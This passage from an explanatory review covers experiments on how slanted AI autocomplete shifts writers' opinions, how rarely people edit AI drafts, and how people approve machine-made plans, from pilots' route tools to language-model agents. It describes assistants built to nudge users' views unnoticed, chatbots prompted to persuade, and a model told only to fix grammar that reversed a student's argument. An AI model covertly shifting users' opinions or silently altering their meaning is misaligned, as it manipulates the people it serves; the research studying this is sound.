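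In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone. Others received suggestions of about 24 words each from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group received no suggestions but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated topics, to disguise what the study was about.

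On a five-point scale, people who had written with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who had written alone. That could happen if nearly half of the participants moved one step, say from "not sure" to a mild yes, and the rest didn't change their answers. The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the live suggestions.

About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted as well. Because they chose to refuse the suggestions, they may not be comparable with the control group as a whole. In the 2023 study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same happened here, those who refused everything started out further from the AI's position than the average participant, and the comparison with the control group would understate how far they moved. They may also have used the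 suggested ideas without the wording. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs of similar sessions and found that suggested topics appeared in people's essays even after accounting for the text they had accepted.

For the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because the Eighth Amendment prohibits cruel and unusual punishment.

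People who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier answers towards its position, and the control group did not. So writing an essay did not by itself push people in that direction, and the difference between the groups reflects a change in what people said rather than an existing difference between them. The topics included the death penalty, on which many Americans have firm views, and Jakesch and colleagues had been unsure whether their result would hold for such questions.

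As in the 2023 study, few participants noticed the assistant's bias. Science News reports that about three-quarters of those given the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

### Why the opinions moved

The simplest explanation for the shift is new information. A participant who had never thought of some advantage of standardised tests might read about it in a suggestion and reasonably change her mind. The comparison with the list was meant to test this. Both groups saw the AI's arguments, but the list changed opinions less than the live suggestions did, so new information explains at most part of the shift. The test isn't perfect, because people can skim a list but have to decide what to do with a suggestion that appears in the middle of a sentence. Some of the live suggestions' extra effect may come from closer reading.

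Jakesch and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the information in the assistant's suggestions persuaded participants. Persuasion by good arguments should build up as people read more of them, but the posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, and by about the same amount throughout. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the posts included words that participants had accepted from the assistant. The posts would therefore lean its way from the start even if the writers' beliefs were changing slowly or not at all.

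Anchoring in the strict sense explains these results poorly. If it were the cause, the effect should have been stronger for the people with the list, who saw the AI's whole case before writing anything. But the people with autocomplete shifted more, even though they saw the case piece by piece, usually after starting a sentence of their own. The assistant also gave people no number or option to stay close to, because it wrote prose, while the survey measured opinions on a scale.

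Selective recall, one of the two main explanations of anchoring, does apply to co-writing. Williams-Ceci mentions a similar possibility, which psychologists call biased scanning, in which one side's arguments are fresher in memory when people answer the survey question. An experiment could test this by asking again days later, when those arguments are no longer fresh, or by having people list the points on both sides before they answer. It would also be useful to have people outline their essay before the assistant switches on, as in a judge-first order. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI, but neither study tested whether this helps. The second experiment in 2026 came closest, since people had stated their opinion weeks earlier and shifted anyway, but an earlier rating commits people much less than an outline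 they have just written.

People may also persuade themselves by writing. Someone who argues for a position in writing has to look for reasons to support it, and may end up believing them. The best evidence for this comes from research without any AI. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) had students at universities in 19 countries write arguments for an unpopular policy, in most places a rise in tuition fees. Afterwards, these students were more favourable to the policy than students who had written about other matters (d = 0.26). The effect was 0.31 when measured as a change from opinions recorded in an earlier session.

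Writing one-sided arguments is therefore enough to produce a shift about as large as the one Jakesch and colleagues found. However, the students had instructions to argue against their own view, while people with a writing assistant could argue whatever they liked. Among people who accepted no suggestions, self-persuasion can explain the shift only if the essays they wrote in their own words still leaned towards the AI's side. Researchers could test how much the writing matters by showing some people the live suggestions as they appear in someone else's essay. If these onlookers shifted as much as the writers, composing the text would not be necessary for the shift.

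A wish to be consistent could produce the same result. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable after arguing for something they don't believe, and they change the belief to remove the discomfort. Theorists have usually held that this requires free choice, because people who had to write the essay can blame the experimenter. Vaidis and colleagues tested this by reminding some students that they could refuse and simply telling others to write. Opinions rose by 1.00 point among students reminded they could refuse and 0.97 among those told to write, compared with 0.47 after a neutral essay, so the choice made no difference. Students who argued for the unpopular policy did report more discomfort, but those who felt most uncomfortable ended up less favourable to it, contrary to the theory. Vaidis and colleagues think the inconsistency itself may still play a part,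 but their results fit self-persuasion at least as well as a drive to remove discomfort.

Participants may also want to appear consistent. Someone who has just written a post praising social media may not want to contradict it in a survey for the same researchers, whatever she believes. Moving the key question away from the essay and hiding it among other topics makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. In the second experiment of 2026, participants had also given an earlier answer, so the wish to appear consistent could have pulled them toward that answer as well as toward what they had just written. A cleaner test would be an anonymous survey by a different research team some weeks later. Without one, it is safe to say only that the assistants changed the opinions people stated.

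Self-persuasion, aided by arguments that were new or fresh in memory, seems the most plausible explanation for these results, though Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to single out one mechanism. If composing text causes the shift, someone who only reads a finished draft and clicks "approve" should be less affected than someone who builds a text out of suggestions.

### Warnings

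In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether making people aware of the AI's bias would reduce its influence. They warned some participants before the writing task and told others directly afterwards. According to Dolan, neither reduced the shift. The coverage differs on how blunt the warning was. Science News compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, whereas in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Naaman describes telling people outright that the AI was biased.

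By contrast, a short warning reduced persuasion in two chatbot experiments reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). In these experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a language model that was trying to change their minds. Some first read a warning that such models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in people's opinions by 48% (95% confidence interval: 37% to 60%). Also telling people which side the model would take had no detectable further effect. The size of the benefit depends on how one averages across topics. On a 100-point scale, opinions in the control groups moved by about 8 points and warnings reduced this by about 2, which looks closer to a quarter than a half.

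*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested a harsher message. Each of the 2,144 participants held a common misconception about economics, and ChatGPT tried to correct it in three rounds of conversation. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the party they opposed, next to a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with one of that party's politicians. This message reduced persuasion by 28%, and the share of participants who gave up the misconception altogether fell from 34% to 22%. ChatGPT's position matched that of most academic economists, so by that standard the message made people less likely to correct a mistake.

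The warned participants also wrote more and argued back more, which may explain why warnings help in a chat but not with autocomplete. A chatbot's message is visibly someone else's argument, so a person who has been warned can answer it. An autocomplete suggestion continues the writer's own sentence in her own voice, and once she accepts it, there is no separate argument left to answer. This explanation is a guess, since the studies also differ in their topics, models and wording.

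The warnings may also have had an effect that the experiment missed by chance. Suppose that the 1,097 participants were split evenly between a control group, an unwarned group and the two groups told of the bias, and that individual answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The difference between a warned and an unwarned group would then have a margin of error of about 0.2 points. If the shift without a warning was again close to half a point, the experiment would usually have missed a reduction of a quarter and might have missed a reduction of half. Taking participants' earlier opinions into account would have made the comparison somewhat more precise. The experiment is good evidence that a warning doesn't eliminate the influence of biased autocomplete, but weaker evidence that a warning has no effect.

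Recognising a model's bias doesn't reliably protect people in a chat either. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans discussed political questions with a liberal-leaning, conservative-leaning or neutral model. Their opinions and budget decisions moved towards the model's bias whichever party they supported, and those who recognised the bias moved no less. People who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected. Participants who noticed the bias did so on their own during the conversation, which may have been too late to help, whereas Orchinik and Rand warned people beforehand.

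### How far the results reach

GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are much less capable than the models people use in late 2026. A current model could support an assigned side more consistently than GPT-3, which failed to do so in more than a third of the sentences it completed, and could better fit its suggestions to what the writer wants to say. Both changes would probably increase the influence on writers' opinions, but no co-writing experiment has shown this. Current tools also draft whole texts, which people seem to leave mostly unchanged. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers edited the paragraphs that AI drafted to express their political opinions only 23% of the time.

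However, the researchers gave their assistants a much stronger slant than an ordinary product is likely to have. Jakesch and colleagues did so deliberately, to find out what such a tool could do. A product with a milder slant would presumably shift opinions less in one sitting, but it would reach many more people and reach them repeatedly.

The finding has held up so far, but only in experiments by one circle of researchers. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that the original team repeated the experiment on a different topic and again saw an effect. The 2026 experiments add five more topics and two more models. No independent team appears to have published a replication, successful or failed.

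No one knows how long the shift lasts either, because both studies asked for opinions soon after a single writing session. Jakesch and colleagues thought the change was probably temporary, and they sent participants an explanation of the study with a balanced overview of the arguments about social media. People who write with the same assistant every working day get no such correction. Their opinions might shift further with each text, or they might learn to recognise the slant and ignore it.

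## How AI drafts set the topics and how little people edit them

The co-writing experiments recorded what people wrote and what they believed afterwards, but not how a suggestion became part of an essay. To study this, Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had each just written a post about social media with an assistant that either praised or criticised social media. The interviewer replayed the session on screen, paused it at moments such as when a suggestion appeared, and asked what the writer had been thinking. The researchers also analysed keystroke logs from 1,291 sessions of Jakesch and colleagues' 2023 experiment. Because these logs come from that experiment, they add detail about it but don't independently replicate it.

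### From suggestion to sentence

One of the three steps Bhat and colleagues describe is "attention capture", in which the writer pauses to think, a suggestion appears at the cursor, and the writer reads it. One participant, a trained writer, said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." This participant began typing fast enough to keep suggestions from appearing.

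In "agreement-governed inclusion", writers keep a suggestion if they agree with it, which is a less demanding test than whether it is what they wanted to say. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Some participants admired the polished sentences and took them as a sign of expertise. Another participant read the suggestions in full until about the fourth sentence, then started accepting them without reading to the end.

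In "post-hoc personalization", the writer accepts the AI's text and then adapts it. One participant accepted a sentence saying that overall, social media is good for society, then deleted "overall" because they were unsure whether the benefits outweigh the harms. The participant then used a real personal experience to explain and support the AI's sentence.

Rejecting a suggestion didn't always remove its influence. Two participants who disagreed with the assistant wrote counterarguments, so they still wrote about the topic it had raised. Three of the 19 participants found the suggestions mainly intrusive, so the sequence doesn't describe everyone equally well.

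### Suggested topics in the finished essays

In the logs, people with an assistant took an average of 31% of their words from it, but they finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds per session. Bhat and colleagues calculated that the control group's pauses would have triggered suggestions for only 72 seconds, so people with the assistant probably spent at least 37 seconds reading and judging suggestions.

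The researchers used language models to sort suggestions and essay text into 20 topics, such as loneliness or news and learning. When people had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that it appeared in their essay were 3.97 times as high as when they had seen none. The odds that it appeared in text they typed themselves were 1.65 times as high. If 20% of people would mention a topic without a suggestion, these ratios correspond to about 50% and 29% mentioning it after seeing one.

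Both ratios are correlations, and they probably overstate the effect of the suggestions. The assistant continued whatever a person had already typed, so someone who began a sentence about loneliness would tend to get suggestions about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues call their work "not strictly causal".

Comparisons between the groups are more reliable because people were randomly assigned to the supportive or the critical assistant. Addiction and distraction accounted for 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in that group's essays, a larger share than in the control group's essays. People with the supportive assistant wrote more about global connections. Both groups covered a narrower range of topics than people writing alone. The assistants therefore changed what people wrote about, although these figures include the suggested words people accepted. Poddar,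 Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation*, had already suggested that such tools may change the topics people choose when they write about themselves.

Suggestions have less influence when they conflict with what a writer expects. Baumler and Daumé (2024), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, asked 414 people to write short stories, some of them with single-word predictions like those on a phone keyboard. One version of the model always suggested words that went against gender stereotypes, such as "she" for a president. Writers overrode these suggestions much more often than suggestions that fitted the stereotype. The predictions led to more stories with female presidents, but stories that broke a stereotype did not outnumber those that followed it in any scenario. Longer suggestions might have had more effect, because a single word is easy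 to overrule and gives no reasons.

### Feeling in control

The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed generally felt in control because they could reject or change anything. One noticed that they had moved away from a neutral position but didn't mind, because they could always undo the change. But the researchers point out that writers "could not choose which AI ideas they saw".

An assistant's choice of topics matters even if people accept only what they believe. A writer might agree with five arguments in favour of social media and five against it. Depending on which five the assistant suggests, the same writer can end up with a favourable or a critical essay and sincerely approve every sentence. The assistant doesn't have to say anything false or change the writer's mind about any of the arguments.

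*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes the same distinction more generally, saying that keeping the final choice over something an AI has made doesn't by itself establish control over the action it carries out.

People's feeling of control seems to come mostly from what the software lets them do. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write a cover letter with an assistant that offered up to five suggestions at a time. They planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions. Half of the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the tool. The others watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it generated and filtered its suggestions.

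People who watched the longer video explanation accepted more faulty suggestions per word and handed in letters with more language errors, although the two groups' letters were otherwise about equally good. Participants said in interviews that they had noticed mistakes in the suggestions, so some must have let errors through knowingly. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system made people trust it too much. The evidence for this is thin. The analysis of accepted errors was exploratory, and a pilot study with eight people had suggested the opposite. Native English speakers also made up 42% of the longer-video group, against 67% of the other group, though a check found no clear effect of native language.

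The share of the text that a writer typed can also overstate how independent they were, because a few accepted phrases can introduce a topic that the writer then develops in their own words. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) cites an experiment in which people accepted 72.3% of the suggestions they asked for and still wrote 72.6% of the final text. They were doing more than delegating, and asking for a suggestion leaves more room to think first than receiving one automatically.

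### Editing a finished draft

Someone who receives a complete draft doesn't have to decide about each sentence as it appears. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues tested what people do with such drafts. For each of three political proposals, the 1,501 British adults in the main study rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote its own version based on the rating, the reasons or the paragraph. The researchers told participants to edit this version until it reflected their opinion.

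People had stated their position, reasons and full case before they saw the AI's text, which made this an unusually thorough judge-first order. They still edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of the edits were small. In 63% of cases, they preferred the AI's paragraph to their own for explaining their view to someone. They preferred their own in 16% and had no preference in the rest. Their own paragraph was already finished, so choosing the AI's saved them no work.

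Röttger and colleagues then showed both kinds of paragraph to 10,017 readers, without telling them that an AI might be involved. The readers rated the texts and guessed at the writers' characteristics. The researchers left out cases in which writers had preferred their own paragraph, so the comparison covers only AI text that the writers had been willing to endorse. They also asked the writers how acceptable it would be for an AI to change each impression. Both measures in the table use a scale from 0 to 100, and an acceptance of 50 is neutral.

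| Impression on readers | Change with the AI's paragraph | Writers' acceptance of such a change |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More politically extreme | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Writers therefore endorsed paragraphs that made them seem more extreme, which most of them said they didn't want. The effect was small compared with the gain in informativeness, but it was in the same direction across models. Readers also thought the writers were more confident, more optimistic, less angry and better educated.

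People sometimes edit AI drafts heavily. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), beginners edited AI-written audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening in a video. They made substantial changes to content, timing and style, although they could still miss subtle inaccuracies or stay close to the draft's wording. Better drafts led to less deletion and fewer major rewrites. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that people improved AI-written abstracts mainly by replacing and cutting text, but the results still differed measurably from human-written abstracts. How much people edit therefore depends partly on the task and the draft's quality, and a draft can still influence the result even when people edit it more.

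### Warnings, instructions and selection

Warnings did not reliably change how often writers edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own. Röttger and colleagues tested them on 669 new writers to see whether people had approved the more extreme paragraphs because they didn't know that an AI could have this effect. Some writers had to acknowledge a warning before editing and again before choosing a paragraph. One version stated that "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". Only 150 to 190 writers saw each version, so the study could have missed a change of a few percentage points.

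The researchers conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. But a writer could believe a general warning and still not see what is extreme about the paragraph on the screen. Showing people how readers had rated their AI paragraph would better test whether they knowingly accept the change.

A third study, with 769 writers, tried changing the drafts instead. All the drafts started from the writers' lists of reasons. Ordinary AI drafts made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position lowered this to 6.2 points, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

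A method called reranking worked better. The model wrote two sets of five candidate paragraphs. The researchers trained one scoring model to predict how readers would perceive the position in each candidate. A second scoring model used the writer's list of reasons to predict how readers would perceive the position in the writer's own paragraph. The system then chose the candidate whose predicted position was closest to the writer's, penalizing candidates more for seeming too extreme than for seeming too moderate.

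Reranking cut the added extremeness by 54.6%, to 3.4 points. It also reduced how often writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own, from 58.9% to 48.8%. Ordinary AI drafts had made writers seem more confident, clear and knowledgeable, which writers welcomed, and the reranked paragraphs did this less. Readers' impressions of these qualities and of extremeness tend to go together, so a developer who removes the added extremeness may also make the product less popular.

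The writers saw only the draft that the system selected. Software that chooses among drafts before anyone reads them can therefore change how opinionated the approved text seems, even when every draft starts from the same reasons.

### Drafts that changed the writer's position

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found a change in the opposite direction. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let a random 55 of them use a version of GPT-4o as they liked. Of these, 28 used it lightly, for example to look things up, and 27 had it write much of the text. A language model classified the heavy users' essays as neutral on the question 68.9% more often than the control group's.

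The heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were as satisfied as people who had written alone. Light users gave about the same answers as the control group and wrote essays with similar content. These effects may therefore depend more on how people use an AI than on whether they have one.

This comparison is weaker than the word "trial" suggests, because participants were randomly assigned access to the AI but chose how much to use it. People with no firm view on money and happiness might have been more willing to let the AI write, and might have written a neutral essay without it. Comparing all 55 people with the control group would avoid this problem, though it would dilute any effect.

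The AI's drafts made people seem more extreme in one study and more neutral in the other, most likely because the model had different information about the writer's position. Röttger and colleagues always gave it that position in some form, and its drafts supported the position more strongly than the writer had. Someone who only asks for an essay on money and happiness, without stating a position, may get a balanced overview. The two studies also differed in their topics and how they measured stance, so this explanation needs testing.

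Abdulhai and colleagues also examined a use that seems safer, in which a person writes the text and the AI only corrects it. They used 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had written a draft, received comments from an expert and revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three AI models with various instructions, including "correct only the grammar" and "make minimal edits".

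The students' own revisions changed the meaning slightly and in different directions. The models' revisions made larger changes that mostly went the same way, even with the narrower instructions. In one example, a student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars don't outweigh the disadvantages, so perhaps America isn't ready for them. A version of Claude Haiku told to fix the grammar wrote that the disadvantages don't outweigh the advantages. It kept the conclusion that America isn't ready, which no longer followed, and dropped the "perhaps".

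Such a change is easy to miss, because a person who asked for grammar corrections has little reason to check the argument again. But the students never saw these revisions, so the study doesn't show how many they would have approved. The study measured meaning with software that places similar texts close together, and a change in style can also move a text. The expert comments may have prompted some changes in content, although the models' shifts in emotional language were even larger without them.

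People might take more care when their reputation is at stake, so Abdulhai and colleagues also examined reviews from ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference that forbade reviewers to generate their reviews with AI. Detection software nevertheless classified 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. The researchers compared reviews of about 9,000 papers that each had one review by a person and one by an AI. The AI reviews gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13, though the study's abstract gives the gap as a full point. They were also more than twice as likely to comment on reproducibility and less likely to comment on clarity.

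A reviewer who submits such a text has accepted the model's choice of what to judge. The comparison doesn't show how far that choice departs from the reviewer's own, because nobody knows what these reviewers would have written unaided, and reviewers who break the rules to save time may care about different things from their colleagues.

### Drafts built from the writer's own views

If an AI's draft expresses a person's position and reasons well, approving it unchanged may be the right decision. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, about half of those who preferred the AI's paragraph said it reflected their opinion better than their own did. This is plausible because an unaided paragraph is an imperfect record of what someone thinks. The AI also helped most where the writer's own text was weakest, raising perceived confidence by 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs had made them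 seem least confident and by 2.6 points for those who already seemed confident.

The researchers compared readers' impressions with the writers' own answers to the same questions to test whether the AI brought out views the writers had failed to express. Readers judged the writers less accurately from the AI's paragraphs than from the writers' own. Giving the model more of the writer's own material reduced the change in readers' impressions but didn't eliminate it. The average change across 20 impressions was 10.5 points when the model had only a rating, and between 4.8 and 6.0 when it had the full paragraph.

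People's feeling that a text is theirs is also not a reliable check on the AI's influence. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to write texts such as wedding vows and apology letters. Each person wrote some texts alone and produced others by editing an AI draft based on details they had supplied. Editing made the drafts more like each person's own style, but by a software measure the edited texts were still closer to AI writing than to what the same people wrote alone. Participants judged both kinds of text equally true to their style, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to edit an AI draft in future.

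Baumler and colleagues point out that the participants may have been right, since the software could be measuring features that don't matter to them. Participants also wrote alone on different tasks from the ones where they edited drafts, which could make the styles look further apart. They didn't send these vows or apologies to anyone, so people may edit more carefully in real life.

Even a writer who notices every change could reasonably approve the AI's paragraph, since they might accept seeming slightly more extreme in exchange for a much clearer and more informative text. The acceptance question covered each change separately, so the answers don't show how people would weigh these changes against each other. On this view, the writers who chose the AI's text made no mistake, but they approved the paragraph as a whole, which is little evidence that they wanted any particular feature of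 it.

The defence is weaker for the sessions that Bhat and colleagues studied, where the assistants received no list of the writer's reasons and introduced new topics. Writers may have agreed with a suggested point about misinformation, but some said they wouldn't have thought of it themselves, and an assistant with the opposite slant would have suggested other points for them to agree with.

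## Experiments in which people approve machine-made plans

The faults in a plan may not appear until someone carries it out, whereas a writer can judge a suggested sentence by reading it. Researchers began studying how people approve machine-made plans decades before language models, using pilots and other operators whose software proposed a route or a mission. Newer experiments use agents, AI systems that carry out a task in several steps, and ask participants to approve the agent's proposed actions or check what it has already done.

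Someone who approves a bad plan may have missed the error, or the plan may have led them away from a better one they would have made alone. Most of these experiments can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't show what people would have planned unaided.

### Pilots choosing a route around a storm

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) did include people who planned without machine proposals. Thirty airline pilots re-routed flights around bad weather, using a tool that showed weather maps and calculated the fuel and arrival time for any route. Ten pilots were randomly assigned to each of three versions of the tool. In the first, pilots drew every route themselves. The second could also propose a route on request, within limits that the pilot set on turbulence and rain. The third had the same functions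 as the second but showed a proposal as soon as the case opened.

The tool treated weather forecasts as certain, so in the third of four cases, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, it proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could have grown together. The table shows how many pilots chose the tool's route or, in the second and fourth cases, its direction around the storm. Pilots who drew their own routes never saw the proposal, so their figures show how often people made the same choice independently.

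| Case | Quality of the proposal | Drew own route | Proposal on request | Proposal shown at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | acceptable | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | better than the alternative | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | poor | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 4 | slightly faster, less cautious | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In the third case, four of the ten pilots who were shown the poor proposal immediately accepted it. Since one in ten chose that route unaided, the proposal probably accounts for about three of the four acceptances. This estimate is uncertain because, with groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide about 30% of the time.

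The first case is stronger evidence that the proposal influenced the pilots, although none of them made a mistake. All 30 flew north of the storm, and every route they chose was reasonable. But most of those who drew their own route kept further from the storm than the tool's route did, while 18 of the 20 who could get a proposal accepted it. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.004). Layton and colleagues had not predicted it, and they admit that they too had overlooked the uncertainty in that forecast.

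The researchers think drawing a route leg by leg made pilots zoom in on the point where they had to decide how close to pass to the storm. There the pilots saw how near it was and considered that the forecast might be wrong. Pilots with a proposal mostly looked at the whole route on a national map, where it seemed fine. Accepting the proposal was also less work than drawing a route, so the difference is not purely anchoring. The proposal did not have to come first, because pilots who looked at the weather and then asked for one accepted it just as often.

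Proposals helped in the second case. Four of the pilots who drew their own route went south, where headwinds increased their fuel use by about 3% and added eight minutes. Three pilots in this group had not looked at the wind map. Of the 20 pilots with access to proposals, 19 went north.

Pilots who accepted the poor route in the third case had considered alternatives. Nine of the ten who saw the proposal at once worked out routes on more than one side of the storms, compared with five of those who drew their own. Several considered a western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence near the end of the flight, and went back to the tool's proposal without examining its risks as closely. One later said he would prefer the western route. Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow a description because these pilots tested the alternatives more strictly than the proposal.

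The tool's proposal depended on how much turbulence and rain its settings allowed. If they allowed none, it proposed the poor eastern route, and if they allowed a little of each, it proposed a western one. The version that showed a proposal at once used the strictest limits by default, so pilots saw the eastern route first, although they could change the limits.

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, a follow-up report, describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) draw on both groups in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*. They conclude that an early proposal affects how people assess the situation and how they compare the options, and that a poor proposal can strongly influence them towards a poor decision.

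Hayes, Larson and Ravinder report in *Weasel*, a paper on military planning software, that the effect seemed weaker when people explored the problem before seeing the computer's solution. This supports having people make their own judgment before they see the machine's. But exploring a problem is less demanding than committing to a plan, and the pilots who explored several routes after seeing the proposal were still not well protected from the effect.

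### A backup plan, and proposals that people reject

A tool could also offer more than one plan. Layton and colleagues suggest showing the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots have to look at the weather to choose between them. They warn that people may then consider only the routes shown and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all of them are poor.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), participants directed several unmanned vehicles, and for each mission a software agent recommended a plan and offered a backup. In three of every eight missions, the recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Participants chose better when the agent gave more information about its reasoning and the likely outcomes, and the extra information did not slow them down or increase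 their workload.

This result is more encouraging than most findings on explanations in medicine, possibly because participants had two concrete plans to compare, so information about one could count in favour of the other. However, participants who took the recommended plan when the backup was better may have missed the outside information, or may have noticed it and deferred to the recommendation anyway. Swapping the labels "recommended" and "backup" for half the participants would separate these explanations. If people's choices followed the label, the recommendation itself would be influencing them.

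People also turn down good proposals. Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn studied whether air traffic controllers resist automation because it solves problems differently than they do. The researchers recorded how controllers resolved conflicts between aircraft in a simulator, and later replayed each controller's own solutions as if a computer had proposed them. The controllers rejected some of these proposals.

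The controllers may have rejected replays of their own solutions because they distrusted advice from a computer. They may also have been inconsistent, since a controller who turns an aircraft left one day may turn it right on another. Researchers could test this by asking controllers to solve the same conflicts twice without advice. If the controllers changed their solution in 20% of cases, a 20% rejection rate for the replays would not show that they resisted the computer's advice.

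Such inconsistency also makes anchoring harder to measure, as it did with the pathologists who judged tissue images two weeks apart. The problem may be worse for plans, because people can usually reach the goal in several acceptable ways and have little reason to choose the same one twice.

### Editing an agent's plan and approving its steps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied people's approval of plans written by a language-model agent, using 248 online participants and six everyday tasks. The agent, based on GPT-3.5, wrote a numbered plan, then turned each step into an action, such as a payment or a booking, in a simulated environment.

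The researchers varied two kinds of involvement. Some participants could add, delete, split or rewrite steps in the plan before the agent started. Some had to approve each action as it came up, and could give feedback or specify a different action. One group did both and another did neither. Three of the agent's plans were correct and three were flawed. The table shows how often each task ended with the right result.

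| Task | Agent's plan | No involvement | Approved actions | Edited plan | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay off a credit card | flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

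Editing clearly helped only with the currency exchange. The user had asked for two transactions, but the agent's plan put both into one step. Because the agent could carry out only one action per step, it always dropped a transaction unless someone split the step. Most people who could edit the plan did not fix this.

Approving the agent's actions helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request when carrying it out. When people could see and correct that choice before it took effect, the success rate rose from about 5% to about 22%.

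Involving people did harm when the plan was already good. Editing lowered the average quality of all three correct plans, and success with the alarms fell from 92% to 79% with the groups combined. A perfect plan can only stay the same or get worse, so editing is likely to do some damage when people don't know which plans need it. Of the 703 edits made with the interface's buttons, 394 were deletions. One participant found the plans "far, far too detailed". People may have cut steps that looked superfluous but contained details the agent needed.

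Participants did not distinguish good plans from flawed ones. He and colleagues asked them whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. In the two groups that could not edit the plans, the reported rates work out to 87% trust for both the three flawed plans and the three correct ones. Some of the trust in flawed plans was reasonable, since the agent usually completed the credit card payment despite the flaw. But 80% to 89% also trusted the currency plan, which failed every time in these groups.

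He and colleagues attribute this trust to how plausible the plans looked. Each plan was clearly structured and covered most of what the user had asked for, so nothing stood out as missing. The participants also couldn't see how the agent would turn a step into an action. The tutorial had explained that each step allowed only one action, but someone new to the system could easily think "buy euros and sell dollars" was a valid step.

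That makes the currency exchange a better test of error-finding than of anchoring. No group wrote a plan from scratch, and people doing so might well have put both transactions in one step too. Another participant's comment fits the default effect better: "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". This person added that a couple of the plans clearly needed revising.

Even when the final plan was of the highest quality, the agent failed in 235 of 717 cases, mostly because it got a detail of an action wrong or could not produce a valid action. Current agents are far more capable than GPT-3.5 and should make fewer such mistakes. But someone who approves a plan in advance still can't see the choices the agent will make while carrying it out.

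### Asking the planner to revise

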